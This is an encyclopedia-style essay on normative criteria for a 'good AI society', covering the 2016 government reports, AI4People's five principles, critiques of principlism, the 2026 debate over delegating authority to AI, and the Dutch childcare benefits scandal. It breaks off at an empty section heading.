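# The "Good AI Society": Normative Criteria and How They Are Put into Practice

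## What a "good AI society" means and where the idea comes from

A good AI society is one whose development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) meets stated standards of what is good or just for its members. The term comes from AI ethics and public policy. It covers the safety and accuracy of individual systems, but also how AI's benefits and burdens are distributed, which decisions people hand over to machines, and who has the authority to settle such matters. Philosophers call such standards normative criteria. They describe what ought to be the case, and people can use them to judge a society, a policy or a system. Since the mid-2010s, governments, expert groups, companies, churches and campaign coalitions have put forward criteria for AI. Writing these criteria has proved easier than operationalising them, which means turning them into something people can do, check or enforce, such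 as a measure, a legal duty or an institution.

Three public documents from 2016 contain early official versions of the idea. They came from the White House, a committee of the European Parliament and a committee of the UK House of Commons. Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, compared the three in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*. They found that the documents shared several values but that none offered an overall vision of the society those values should serve.

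### The reports of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, in the last months of the Obama administration. The report drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to an open request for comments. It emphasised AI's promise for the public good, in fields such as health care, transport and criminal justice, and favoured light regulation. Where existing rules already covered a risk, as with cars and aircraft, officials should first ask whether those rules were adequate. Where new rules would slow useful inventions, officials should look for ways to lower the cost without harming safety or fair competition. Cath and colleagues saw innovation as the report's unifying idea: AI brings growth, growth is good for society, and government should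 mostly not interfere. They objected that the Council relied on unstated free-market assumptions, and that self-regulation would tend to favour industry's goals over everyone else's.

Unlike the other two texts, the European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs' *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) was a draft, written by the committee's rapporteur, Mady Delvaux. It is dated 31 May, although Cath and colleagues' abstract places it in October with the other two. The committee was still working on it in October, when the European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs' *Amendment 1* (2016), the first in a batch of 132, was dated the 26th. A resolution of the full chamber, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), followed on 16 February 2017.

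Delvaux's main subject was liability, meaning who pays when a robot causes harm. She also called for rules that reflect "intrinsically European and humanistic values", a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots, and a charter with a code of conduct for engineers. The ethical framework would rest on the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on three principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and autonomy (respecting people's own decisions). The expert forum AI4People included all three in its five principles for Europe in 2018. Delvaux also asked member states to seriously consider a general basic income. Cath and colleagues welcomed the large role for public authorities. They regretted that she treated AI as a component of robots, which left out software without a body, and that she did not name transparency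 or accountability among her guiding principles.

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) also came out on 12 October. The MPs had received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. They thought it too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. Their main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, which would draw up principles, advise the government and encourage public debate. Cath and colleagues, all five of whom listed the Turing Institute among their affiliations, called this an excellent suggestion. They were less happy that the MPs seemed to have visited only one AI company, Google DeepMind.

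Cath and colleagues found that all three documents share the values of transparency, accountability and a positive effect on the economy and society. Their criticism of Delvaux's draft suggests that this overlap is weaker than it sounds. Accountability enters the draft mainly through the rules on liability, and transparency mainly through a model licence for robot designers.

The documents did not explain how responsibility, cooperation and values fit together. Each named somebody to lead: the US government with private industry, the European Commission with a new agency, and the UK government with a standing commission. None described the society that this cooperation was supposed to produce. Cath and colleagues conceded that the drafters may never have intended to, and that defence has some merit. The European committee concentrated on civil liability because the EU had clear power to legislate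 there, and a House of Commons committee can only make proposals, to which the government replies.

Cath and colleagues still wanted a vision, for two reasons. First, in what they called mature information societies, people take digital technology for granted as the background to everything they do. The more a society depends on AI, the less its members may notice AI's influence on their values, so they have reason to choose a direction early. Second, companies carried out most of the research and had led the public discussion for a decade, sometimes together with universities. If governments offered no vision, companies would keep setting the standard by default. Cath and colleagues found this understandable but unacceptable, because voters cannot hold a company to account and a company has no duty to plan how to share the benefits fairly.

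### A council and a guiding idea

Their remedy has two parts, an institution and a concept. The institution is an international, independent Council on AI and Data Ethics. It would grow out of a multi-stakeholder process, in which governments, companies, civil society and researchers shape rules or policies together. The council would advise all of these groups on long-term strategy. Its first task would be foresight, which means describing the future that people would like AI to help bring about, before anyone issued detailed ethical advice. The United Nations bodies working on AI in 2026 resemble this council.

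Cath and colleagues argued that governments should convene the process and then give up control of it. Governments have the standing to bring everyone together because, unlike companies and researchers, they have a democratic mandate to regulate and must answer for their decisions. But a council under government control would give one participant a privileged position. An independent council would let everyone whom AI affects contribute on an equal footing, and keep contributing as the technology changed.

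This argument contains a tension, because it lets governments lead on the grounds that they are accountable, yet the council they create would answer to no electorate. The tension is tolerable as long as the council only advises and elected governments keep the power to make law, but it would grow if governments began to adopt the council's advice routinely. Cath and colleagues also left open who would appoint and pay the members, and the council's independence largely depends on both. They cited as a precedent the organisations that set technical standards for the internet, where participants work from the bottom up. Standard-setting is not always so open, however. In 2021, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues warned that interest groups face high barriers to taking part in the European bodies that would work out the details of the EU's AI rules.

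The concept is human dignity, the worth that every person has as a person and that others must respect. Because it belongs to each individual, dignity counts against a policy that raises total welfare while treating some people as acceptable losses. The White House's "public good" cannot do this alone. Cath and colleagues worried about people who adapt themselves to inflexible machines, who follow a system's predictions inside a bubble of their own making, or whom profiling software sorts into generic categories that they cannot escape.

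Cath and colleagues acknowledged that many writers regard dignity as an empty concept. People do mean different things by it, as the debate over robots that care for old or disabled people shows. Delvaux warned that replacing human carers could dehumanise care, and she admitted that the effects on dignity would be hard to estimate. In London, the campaign group Population Matters told MPs that robots could help people with disabilities to move about and "offer them a voice". Someone who can wash and dress with a machine's help may well find that more dignified than depending on a stranger. Both sides can appeal to dignity, so the concept does not seem to settle the dispute.

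Cath and colleagues replied that they meant dignity in the sense it has in human rights law. The word appears in the preamble and first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they considered the idea an implicit assumption of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The concept therefore has an established legal, political and ethical use that people planning for AI can build on. This is a fair answer to the charge of emptiness, because the legal texts tie dignity to a list of rights with some definite content. It is a weaker answer to the charge of ambiguity, because two people can accept every article of the Charter and still disagree about the care robot.

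### Many valid visions, but not any vision

By 2021 more than 60 states had published policy documents on AI, so there were far more visions to compare. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021), again including Taddeo and Floridi, chose depth over breadth and compared only the EU and the US in *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*. They asked which vision was ethically more desirable, judging both its stated aims and how likely those aims were to be achieved in practice. They also asked whether the two visions were close enough for deep cooperation.

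Anyone making such a ranking needs a view on whether visions of a good society can be ranked. Roberts and colleagues favoured ethical pluralism, the view that several visions can be valid if they rest on some widely shared values. They rejected the extremes on either side of it. Absolutists hold that exactly one vision is valid, whatever a society's history and culture, while extreme relativists hold that nobody can justify any judgement about the merits of different visions. Roberts and colleagues thought the shared values were likely to include democracy, justice, privacy, human rights and environmental protection. Societies may interpret or prioritise these values differently. The group compared this to the 15 types of domestic electrical plug used around the world, which differ in shape but share enough essential features for adapters to work.

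This kind of pluralism sets a minimum standard. It rules out a vision with no place for human rights, but Roberts and colleagues recognised that it gives no basis for choosing between two visions that both meet the standard. They therefore also judged the two strategies by moral reasoning from their own ethical perspectives, while accepting a large degree of difference.

On domestic policy, they found the EU's approach ethically superior because European policymakers had put protecting citizens' rights first, while the US federal government had prioritized national competitiveness and left most AI governance to companies. Self-regulation, they argued, leaves room for ethics washing, the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible or delay binding rules. They cited Google's dismissal of the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as a sign of how little internal checks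 can do against a company's basic practices.

They also criticised EU policymakers for neglecting the greenhouse gas emissions from training AI models, the privacy of groups as opposed to individuals, and disruption to society as a whole, such as the polarisation of public debate by recommendation software. EU countries were also unevenly prepared. In one index of government readiness for AI, Finland ranked 55 places above Croatia.

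Part of the EU's lead in 2021 came from the AI Act, which was still a draft that negotiators could change and under which most providers of high-risk systems would have checked their own compliance. The verdict in the EU's favour also depends on the added step, because a critic who cared more about prosperity or national security could accept the same shared values, rank them differently and prefer the American strategy. The list of values is also open to question. Roberts and colleagues wanted values "viewed at national and international levels as desirable", so the minimum depends on what people already agree about, and wide agreement can be mistaken.

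Roberts and colleagues also found that the EU and the US lacked a common understanding of trustworthy AI, even though both supported the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Both valued privacy, for example, yet in July 2020 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from the EU to the US, gave inadequate protection. The researchers concluded that principles alone give little indication of how people will develop and use ethical AI or what a good AI society looks like.

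### From value to enforcement

The chain from a shared value to a change in conduct has five links: value, principle, requirement, indicator and enforcement. The White House report contains part of an example. In it, the National Science and Technology Council recommended that federal agencies review the terms of their grants to state and local governments for AI systems that help make important decisions about individuals. Products bought with the grants should come with evidence that they are effective and fair. A county might, for example, use such a grant to buy software that advises judges on bail.

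| Link | What it is | The bail software |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something that people hold to be good or right | Equal treatment before the law |
| Principle | A general statement of how to act on the value | AI that informs decisions about individuals should be fair |
| Requirement | A definite duty that falls on a definite party | The county may spend the grant only on software with evidence of fairness |
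| Indicator | An observation or measurement that shows whether the party has done its duty | How often the software wrongly rates defendants as high-risk, for each ethnic group |
| Enforcement | What someone with the power to act does about a failure | The agency withholds the rest of the grant |

The Council's recommendation covers the principle and most of the requirement. It contains no measure of fairness and no penalty, so the last two rows illustrate how an agency might add them. Without a measure and a penalty, the county could satisfy its grant terms with a brochure from the supplier.

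Each step down the chain also involves a choice that the step above does not settle. One official might use overall accuracy as the indicator and find the software equally accurate for two ethnic groups. Another, acting on the same principle, might count only wrongful high-risk ratings and find that one group receives far more of them. People can easily agree on fairness because the agreement leaves this dispute for later, and whoever picks the indicator will in practice decide much of what fairness means.

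### Stakeholders, citizens and representatives

It therefore matters who makes these choices, and in what role. A stakeholder is a person or organisation with an interest in the outcome, such as an AI company, a trade union or a patients' association, and takes part to represent that interest. A citizen, as a member of a political community, has an equal claim to a say in its rules because they bind every member, whether or not they care about AI. Voters give an elected representative the authority to make binding decisions, and can withdraw it at the next election. One person can have all three roles, such as an MP who owns shares in a technology company, but each role gives a different reason to listen to them.

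Witnesses before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee did not distinguish between these roles. Dave Coplin of Microsoft wanted a conversation among the technology industry, the government, non-governmental organisations and "the people who will ultimately consume the services", which includes the public as customers. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt recommended a broad community of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, and representatives of industry and ministries, but did not mention the general public. In March 2016 Sciencewise, the UK's national centre for public dialogue on science policy, had held a robotics workshop with "the Public" in its title, but the invitees were policymakers, academics and industry leaders.

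Stakeholders should be heard because they often know things that others don't. Paul Doyle of Hereward College, which supports young people with disabilities, told the MPs of a "massive disconnect" between the assistive robots that university laboratories produce and what people need in their homes. But his students contribute knowledge of their own needs, which is different from a citizen's judgement about questions such as how far the police should use AI.

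In *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, its evidence to the same inquiry, the public participation charity Involve argued for building public dialogue into policymaking and warned the MPs against relying on a narrow range of expert stakeholders. Other witnesses also favoured dialogue, but for quite different purposes. Some hoped it would build trust in the technology or correct misconceptions. Others, including the government, wanted to understand people's concerns better. Only a few thought the public should help direct the development of AI, the only one of these purposes that gives people a share in the decision as citizens.

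The council that Cath and colleagues proposed is a body of stakeholders. Governments would bring elected authority to it, but civil society groups speak for their members or their causes, and no seat is reserved for citizens as such. The MPs went a little further, proposing a commission that would include members of the public alongside scientists, lawyers, philosophers, companies and non-governmental organisations, as well as a programme of wide public dialogue. They did not say who would choose those members of the public, or whether they would represent anyone besides themselves.

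## AI4People's five principles for Europe, 2018

Two years after the reports of 2016, the expert forum AI4People tried to supply the vision that Cath and colleagues had found missing. Atomium–EISMD, a European institute for science, media and democracy, launched the forum in February 2018. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher and one of Cath's co-authors, chaired its scientific committee of 12 experts. Most were academics, but IBM, the internet company Naver and the trade association DigitalEurope each had someone among the authors. In November, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) published *AI4People*, a framework for a "Good AI Society". It starts from the opportunities and risks of AI, sets out five ethical principles and ends with 20 policy recommendations.

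### Opportunities, risks and the cost of holding back

The framework starts from human dignity and flourishing. The committee divided these into four aspects of people's lives and paired an opportunity with a risk in each.

| Aspect | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who people can become | Machines do the dull work and leave people more time for culture, study and better jobs | Old skills lose their value too fast, and the costs fall unequally |
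| What people can do | With AI's support, people do more, better and faster | People treat the systems as beyond understanding, and nobody takes responsibility for them |
| What people can achieve | Societies cure diseases, run transport better and distribute resources more fairly | People hand over decisions they should supervise, and can no longer notice or correct mistakes |
| How people interact | AI helps many parties coordinate on problems such as climate change | People change their habits to suit the machines |

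The risks come from careless overuse or from deliberate misuse, as when criminals use AI for email scams. Floridi and colleagues also considered the harm of underuse. Fear, ignorance or overreaction may lead a society to regulate too heavily, invest too little or turn against the technology, as happened with genetically modified crops. On this view, it is not necessarily safer for a government to hold AI back, because people whom AI would have helped go without that help.

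The vocabulary slightly favours adoption, because the committee took "use" to mean good use and attributed underuse to what it broadly called the wrong reasons. The scheme has no obvious category for a town that rejects facial recognition cameras after a well-informed debate.

The committee also denied that people lose agency in proportion to what they delegate. A society could choose a system that nudges its members towards lower emissions, much as a dieter decides not to buy chocolate. The committee argued that such "self-nudging" preserves autonomy because people have chosen it themselves. This argument is more convincing for the dieter than for the society, where a majority would be choosing nudges for those who voted against them too.

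### From 47 principles to five

Floridi and colleagues did not write their principles from scratch. They collected six recent sets:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2017
- the Montreal Declaration, which grew out of a forum at the University of Montreal
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, to which 250 people contributed through the engineers' association IEEE
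- a statement by the European Commission's standing group on ethics
- five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups

Together these contain 47 principles. The committee sorted them under beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the four principles of medical ethics. Medical ethicists call the underlying method principlism. Doctors and ethics committees using it judge cases by a short list of general principles with no fixed ranking. They specify what each principle requires in the case and balance the principles where they conflict.

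Beneficence covered well-being, the common good and the health of the planet. Non-maleficence covered privacy, security and caution about how capable AI should become. Justice covered eliminating discrimination, sharing benefits and protecting arrangements such as social insurance.

The committee then added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). The committee argued that medical ethics could do without this principle because everyone knows who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change life for nearly everyone else, and often only experts can understand how these systems work, if anyone can. Explicability also supports the other four principles. People need to understand something of what a system does to tell whether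 it does good or harm and to decide sensibly what to hand over to it, and justice requires knowing whom to hold responsible when the outcome is bad.

The sorting lost some detail. The Montreal Declaration calls for the well-being of "all sentient creatures", but the committee's summary of beneficence mentions only people and the planet. The Asilomar warning about AI that repeatedly improves itself falls under the same heading as data privacy, although the two require very different precautions.

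### Deciding to delegate

Autonomy needed the most adjustment. In medicine, patients typically lose it against their will, for example when illness leaves them unable to decide, whereas people who use AI willingly give up some of their decisions. Floridi and colleagues therefore proposed a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which humans keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may delegate a decision when a reason such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, but they must in principle be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

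A dispute among AI companies in November 2026 tests how much this model permits. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this, but she also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said publicly in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken in favor of keeping people in charge.

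Amodei replied the same day that he did not want people to surrender their free will and that the suggestion was absurd. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). His view of the second was mixed, because he thought that letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs could save many lives, but that companies might need to limit how far AI builds the next generation of AI by itself.

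The decide-to-delegate model leads to much the same verdicts. It allows people to let a machine drive as long as they can take back control, but not to hand over government for good. Altman, who also called a gradual handover a terrible idea, could accept this too. But Amodei's stated position is stricter than AI4People's in one respect. In his reply, quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he ruled out ever trading self-determination for efficiency or security. Floridi and colleagues named efficacy as a reason that can outweigh the loss of control. Someone who believes that AI will one day write better laws than parliaments can appeal to that clause to argue for letting it do so. The only remaining obstacle is the condition that people can reverse the delegation, which the committee required only "in principle".

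In practice, a pilot can take back control of the aircraft only if he still knows how to fly. The committee warned that if people lost their skills in aviation and medical diagnosis, they would be exposed when a system failed. Castro quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance or politics. Voters in that position could formally cancel a delegation but be unable to do the work themselves. The danger also builds up gradually, because someone who applies the test to one delegation at a time may approve each one, even though the resulting dependence as a whole would fail.

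The model also assumes that somebody decides to delegate. People who give up control because they think they have no alternative have not made that decision. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of institutions. He said people share it because they think the outcome inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who did not want humanity to lose control but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived.

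Observers disagree about what Amodei believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found his denial that he supports a handover to AI consistent with his earlier public statements, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from his writing that he does support one. Which humans get to decide matters more for AI4People's model than what Amodei believes. Floridi and colleagues acknowledged that people have unequal power to decide, and a company that automates its own research may be choosing for everyone. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. Decide-to-delegate is open to the same criticism until someone specifies which decisions people should keep.

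### Twenty action points, and what became of four

The committee did propose that governments draw up such a list, as one of 20 action points. Under three of the points, policymakers would assess existing arrangements, such as the ability of civil courts to remedy harm caused by AI. Under eight, they would develop new ones, including audits for unfair bias and a fund to help workers move into new kinds of jobs. Six are for financial incentives, including funding for research on public attitudes and incentives for zones where companies can test AI under relaxed rules. The last three would support professional codes of conduct, ethical oversight by company boards, and public education. In most of the points, the committee recommended creating a requirement, an indicator or a means of enforcement, but did not specify its content.

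The committee wanted the list of tasks that AI should not take over to come from public participation and a continuing dialogue among government, industry and civil society. The closest provision in the EU's AI Act of 2024 is Article 5, which bans practices such as social scoring and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The first bans took effect in February 2025. But legislators negotiated the bans, which forbid certain uses of AI without reserving any class of decisions for people. The GDPR comes closer to what the committee wanted. Since May 2018, six months before the framework appeared, it has given people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

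Floridi and colleagues proposed an oversight agency like the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs before companies may sell them. In 2024 the European Commission instead set up an AI Office inside its own administration. The Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but does not approve them before release, and national authorities supervise most other systems. The committee also proposed monitoring products after release, and the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do this and to report serious incidents.

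AI4People proposed an AI ombudsperson to look into allegedly unfair uses of AI, a simple complaints procedure and compulsory insurance. The AI Act does not create an ombudsperson. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but the Act does not give them a claim to compensation. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring a revised product liability directive, which covers software, into national law.

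The committee also wanted a "trust comparison index" so that buyers could compare AI products by trustworthiness as well as price. The Act extends the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, to high-risk AI systems. A product either carries the mark or does not, so the mark cannot help a buyer choose between two products that both have it.

None of the four proposals therefore entered the Act in the committee's original form. Similarities between the proposals and the Act do not prove influence, since EU legislators had many advisers. The influence of the five principles is clearer, because the Commission's expert group on AI proposed four very similar ones in 2019, leaving out beneficence.

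### What agreement on words shows

Floridi and colleagues called the overlap among their six documents "impressive and reassuring". Others have since surveyed many more. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that accountability, fairness and privacy appear in about 80 percent of them, and also lists reviews of 36, 47 and 70 documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, used the largest sample and identified 17 principles in 200 documents from more than 30 countries. According to *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, a newer survey of how organisations' policies vary by sector, transparency and related ideas came up most often in those documents, and five other principles appeared in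 more than half of them.

Jobin and colleagues published a count for each principle. Their categories match AI4People's only roughly.

| AI4People's principle | Nearest categories in the review by Jobin and colleagues | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence | 41 |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence; privacy | 60; 47 |
| Autonomy | Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Justice | Justice and fairness | 68 |
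| Explicability | Transparency; responsibility | 73; 60 |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Beneficence and autonomy, two of the four principles that the committee took from medicine, each appear in fewer than half. The committee added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility and accountability, and both of these are among the most common.

The 84 documents counted are not all independent of one another. They include AI4People's framework and all six of its sources, one of them in two versions, and Effy Vayena co-wrote both the framework and the review. Organisations in the US and the UK issued 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country issued any of its own.

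The surveys show that a common vocabulary exists, which has some value because a ministry that publishes an AI strategy without mentioning privacy can expect questions. But they don't show that people agree on what to do. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed over what the principles mean, why they matter, what they apply to and how to carry them out. To achieve transparency, for example, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some goals also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who control their own data may refuse to supply it.

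Wide agreement among guidelines can also hide what they all omit. *AI Ethics Guidelines* criticises the hundreds of guidelines that now exist for leaving out animals, which AI4People's summary also left out. Enforcement gets little attention too, and only 4 of the guidelines in Hagendorff's comparison mention certification of AI products.

### Is AI enough like medicine?

Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the consensus hides deep disagreement. As with the bail software, the disagreement appears only when someone has to apply a word such as fairness. The same happens in medicine, but medicine has four resources for handling disagreement, all of which AI development lacks.

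The first is a common aim. Doctors work for the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers answer to employers and shareholders, and the people a system affects may not be its customers.

Doctors also inherit professional norms, many of which followed disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, and the US Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Software developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what makes a good practitioner.

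Medicine also has tested methods for applying its principles. Doctors usually follow hospital policies, precedents and the rulings of ethics committees, which have turned the principles into rules for ordinary cases. In software design, academics have devised ways to bring in values, but companies have seldom tried them, and these methods provide no good measure of how far the finished product reflects those values.

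Finally, medicine holds its practitioners accountable. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, whereas a software engineer expelled from his professional association can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' everyday decisions. He also cited a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that a code makes a discernible difference only where an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it.

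A fair reply is that AI4People never offered principles alone. Its action points include an agency, a system of redress and duties for professionals. Mittelstadt proposes similar measures, such as independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk AI. But the committee wanted the professional codes to be self-regulatory, and the evidence on codes counts against relying on them.

The contrast with medicine is also weaker where AI enters an existing profession. A radiologist who uses diagnostic software still owes her patient the same duty, but the company that trained the software does not. That company has made choices she cannot see, such as how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it.

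Mittelstadt, a critic of the approach based on principles, wrote that one could call it a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users. The AI Act goes part of the way by backing its requirements with fines, which supply some of the missing accountability. But its duties resemble those of a manufacturer, who must sell a safe product, more than those of a doctor, who must put the patient first.

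### Does AI need to explain itself?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins objected to explicability, the principle the committee had added. He argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. Much AI does low-risk work, and he argued that a general demand for explicability would needlessly deprive people of its benefits.

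Even when a decision does need explaining, Robbins argued, an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. A bank that receives an explanation for a refused loan must know that income may count and ethnicity may not. But if the bank already has the full list of acceptable considerations, he argued, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need AI that learns its own rules.

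AI4People can answer the complaint about low-risk uses because its action point on explanations covers only systems that make "socially significant decisions". The catch is harder to answer, but it seems to depend on the assumption that people must know all the good reasons before they can recognise a bad one. A loan officer who cannot list everything that makes a borrower reliable may still see that the borrower's first name should not matter. Explanations can therefore help people reject faulty systems even when nobody could have written the correct rules in advance. Robbins's objection also has little bearing on the accountability half of explicability, because a bank can answer for a system it cannot explain.

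### When the principles conflict

The principles can conflict. In a hypothetical case, a hospital must choose between two models that screen scans for cancer. The first finds 94 percent of cancers, but nobody can explain why it flags a particular scan. The second finds 90 percent and shows the doctor which features of the scan it relied on. Both raise the same number of false alarms.

Among 1,000 patients with cancer, the opaque model misses 60 and the explainable one misses 100. In a programme that screens 100,000 people, of whom 600 have cancer, the explainable model would miss 24 more of them. Beneficence and non-maleficence seem to favour the opaque model, and explicability favours the explainable one. Autonomy could support either, since a patient may want reasons or just the better test. The framework has no rule for weighing additional missed cancers against explanations.

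The hospital can make some progress in choosing between the models by treating explicability as a means to the other principles, which is mostly how Floridi and colleagues defended it. Suppose the hospital might buy new scanners that confuse both models. Doctors who can see the explainable model's reasons would notice the fault and correct it, so that model would still find 90 percent of cancers. The opaque model would drop from 94 to 70 percent without anyone noticing. If p is the probability that this happens, the opaque model finds 94 − 24p percent of cancers on average, which equals 90 percent when p is one in six. If p is lower, the opaque model still finds more cancers on average, and the hospital can try to reduce the risk further by regularly checking the model's results against confirmed diagnoses.

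The calculation works only if explanations matter solely for their effect on health. The committee also wanted people to be able to get a clear explanation of significant decisions, especially when something has gone wrong. A patient whose cancer the hospital missed may feel entitled to an explanation even if it could not have helped her. Even if we knew p exactly, we would still have to decide how many missed cancers to accept in order to honor that entitlement.

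Critics of principlism have long made this point. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990) that the principles work as a checklist of topics, without an underlying theory to settle conflicts between them. Defenders reply that a fixed ranking would do worse. Four points of accuracy may be worth a great deal in cancer screening and much less in a loan decision, where the applicant needs reasons in order to contest a refusal. This is a good argument against giving the principles the same weights in every case, but it means that the hospital's managers, or whoever else does the balancing, must justify their choice on grounds other than the wide agreement on the principles.

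They could also avoid part of the choice by running both models and calling back anyone either one flags. The hospital would then find at least 94 percent of cancers, probably with more false alarms, and would have to tell some patients they need a biopsy when nobody can explain why.

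## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, judged by theories of justice and freedom

AI4People's five principles have no fixed ranking, so the hospital's managers could not use them to decide what to put first. Theories of justice and freedom are meant to provide a ranking, or at least reasons for choosing one. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a hard test of these theories. For years, the Dutch tax authority drove families into debt over small paperwork errors. It used a self-learning model to help choose whom to check, and the courts upheld its repayment demands until 2019.

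### From an allowance to a debt

Childcare allowance is an income-dependent payment towards the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 Dutch households were receiving it in 2020. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance. In the early years, the department's computers were so inadequate that it sometimes didn't check a claim until five years later.

*Unprecedented injustice* (Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, 2020), a report by members of the Dutch House of Representatives, reconstructs what followed. Under an "all or nothing" approach, the department set a parent's allowance at zero if it found an error, such as a partly unpaid personal contribution. A parent who had received €12,000 and still owed the childcare provider a few hundred euros could have to repay the full €12,000. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused her a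 personal repayment plan, and she had to pay in 24 monthly instalments of €500. If parents failed to pay, officials could seize their cars and force them to sell their homes. Uijlenbroek, a former head of the tax authority, acknowledged in his written statement (*Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, 2020) that some demands ran to tens of thousands of euros and pushed families into poverty.

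Political pressure made matters worse after the press revealed in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits. The department received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. A new anti-fraud team targeted childcare organisations it suspected of fraud, and the department stopped the allowances of all their customers before anyone had investigated the individual parents.

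The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families in 2017. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ended the all-or-nothing approach. The inquiry committee reported in December 2020 that parliament, the government and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law. On 15 January 2021 the prime minister, Mark Rutte, sent parliament his government's response, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), and the government resigned the same day.

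Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. More than 69,000 people applied, and officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). Official answers published by the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026) put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total at more than €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

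Many of them are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as lost income or the loss of a home. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), dated 3 July, State Secretary Palmen counted more than 20,000 such claims and expected about 26,000. The government wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. A new scheme meant to speed this up had dealt with just over 500 parents in its first six months, and about 75 had signed a settlement.

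Palmen also rejected a report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen argued that the surviving records show that the department sent standard letters, but not how parents answered them. Palmen said only a complete reassessment could settle the matter, but refused to order one. The state has in effect reversed its attitude to error since 2013, when it accepted the risk of pursuing honest parents in order to catch fraudsters. It now accepts the risk of compensating some people it did not wrong.

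### What the model did and what people did

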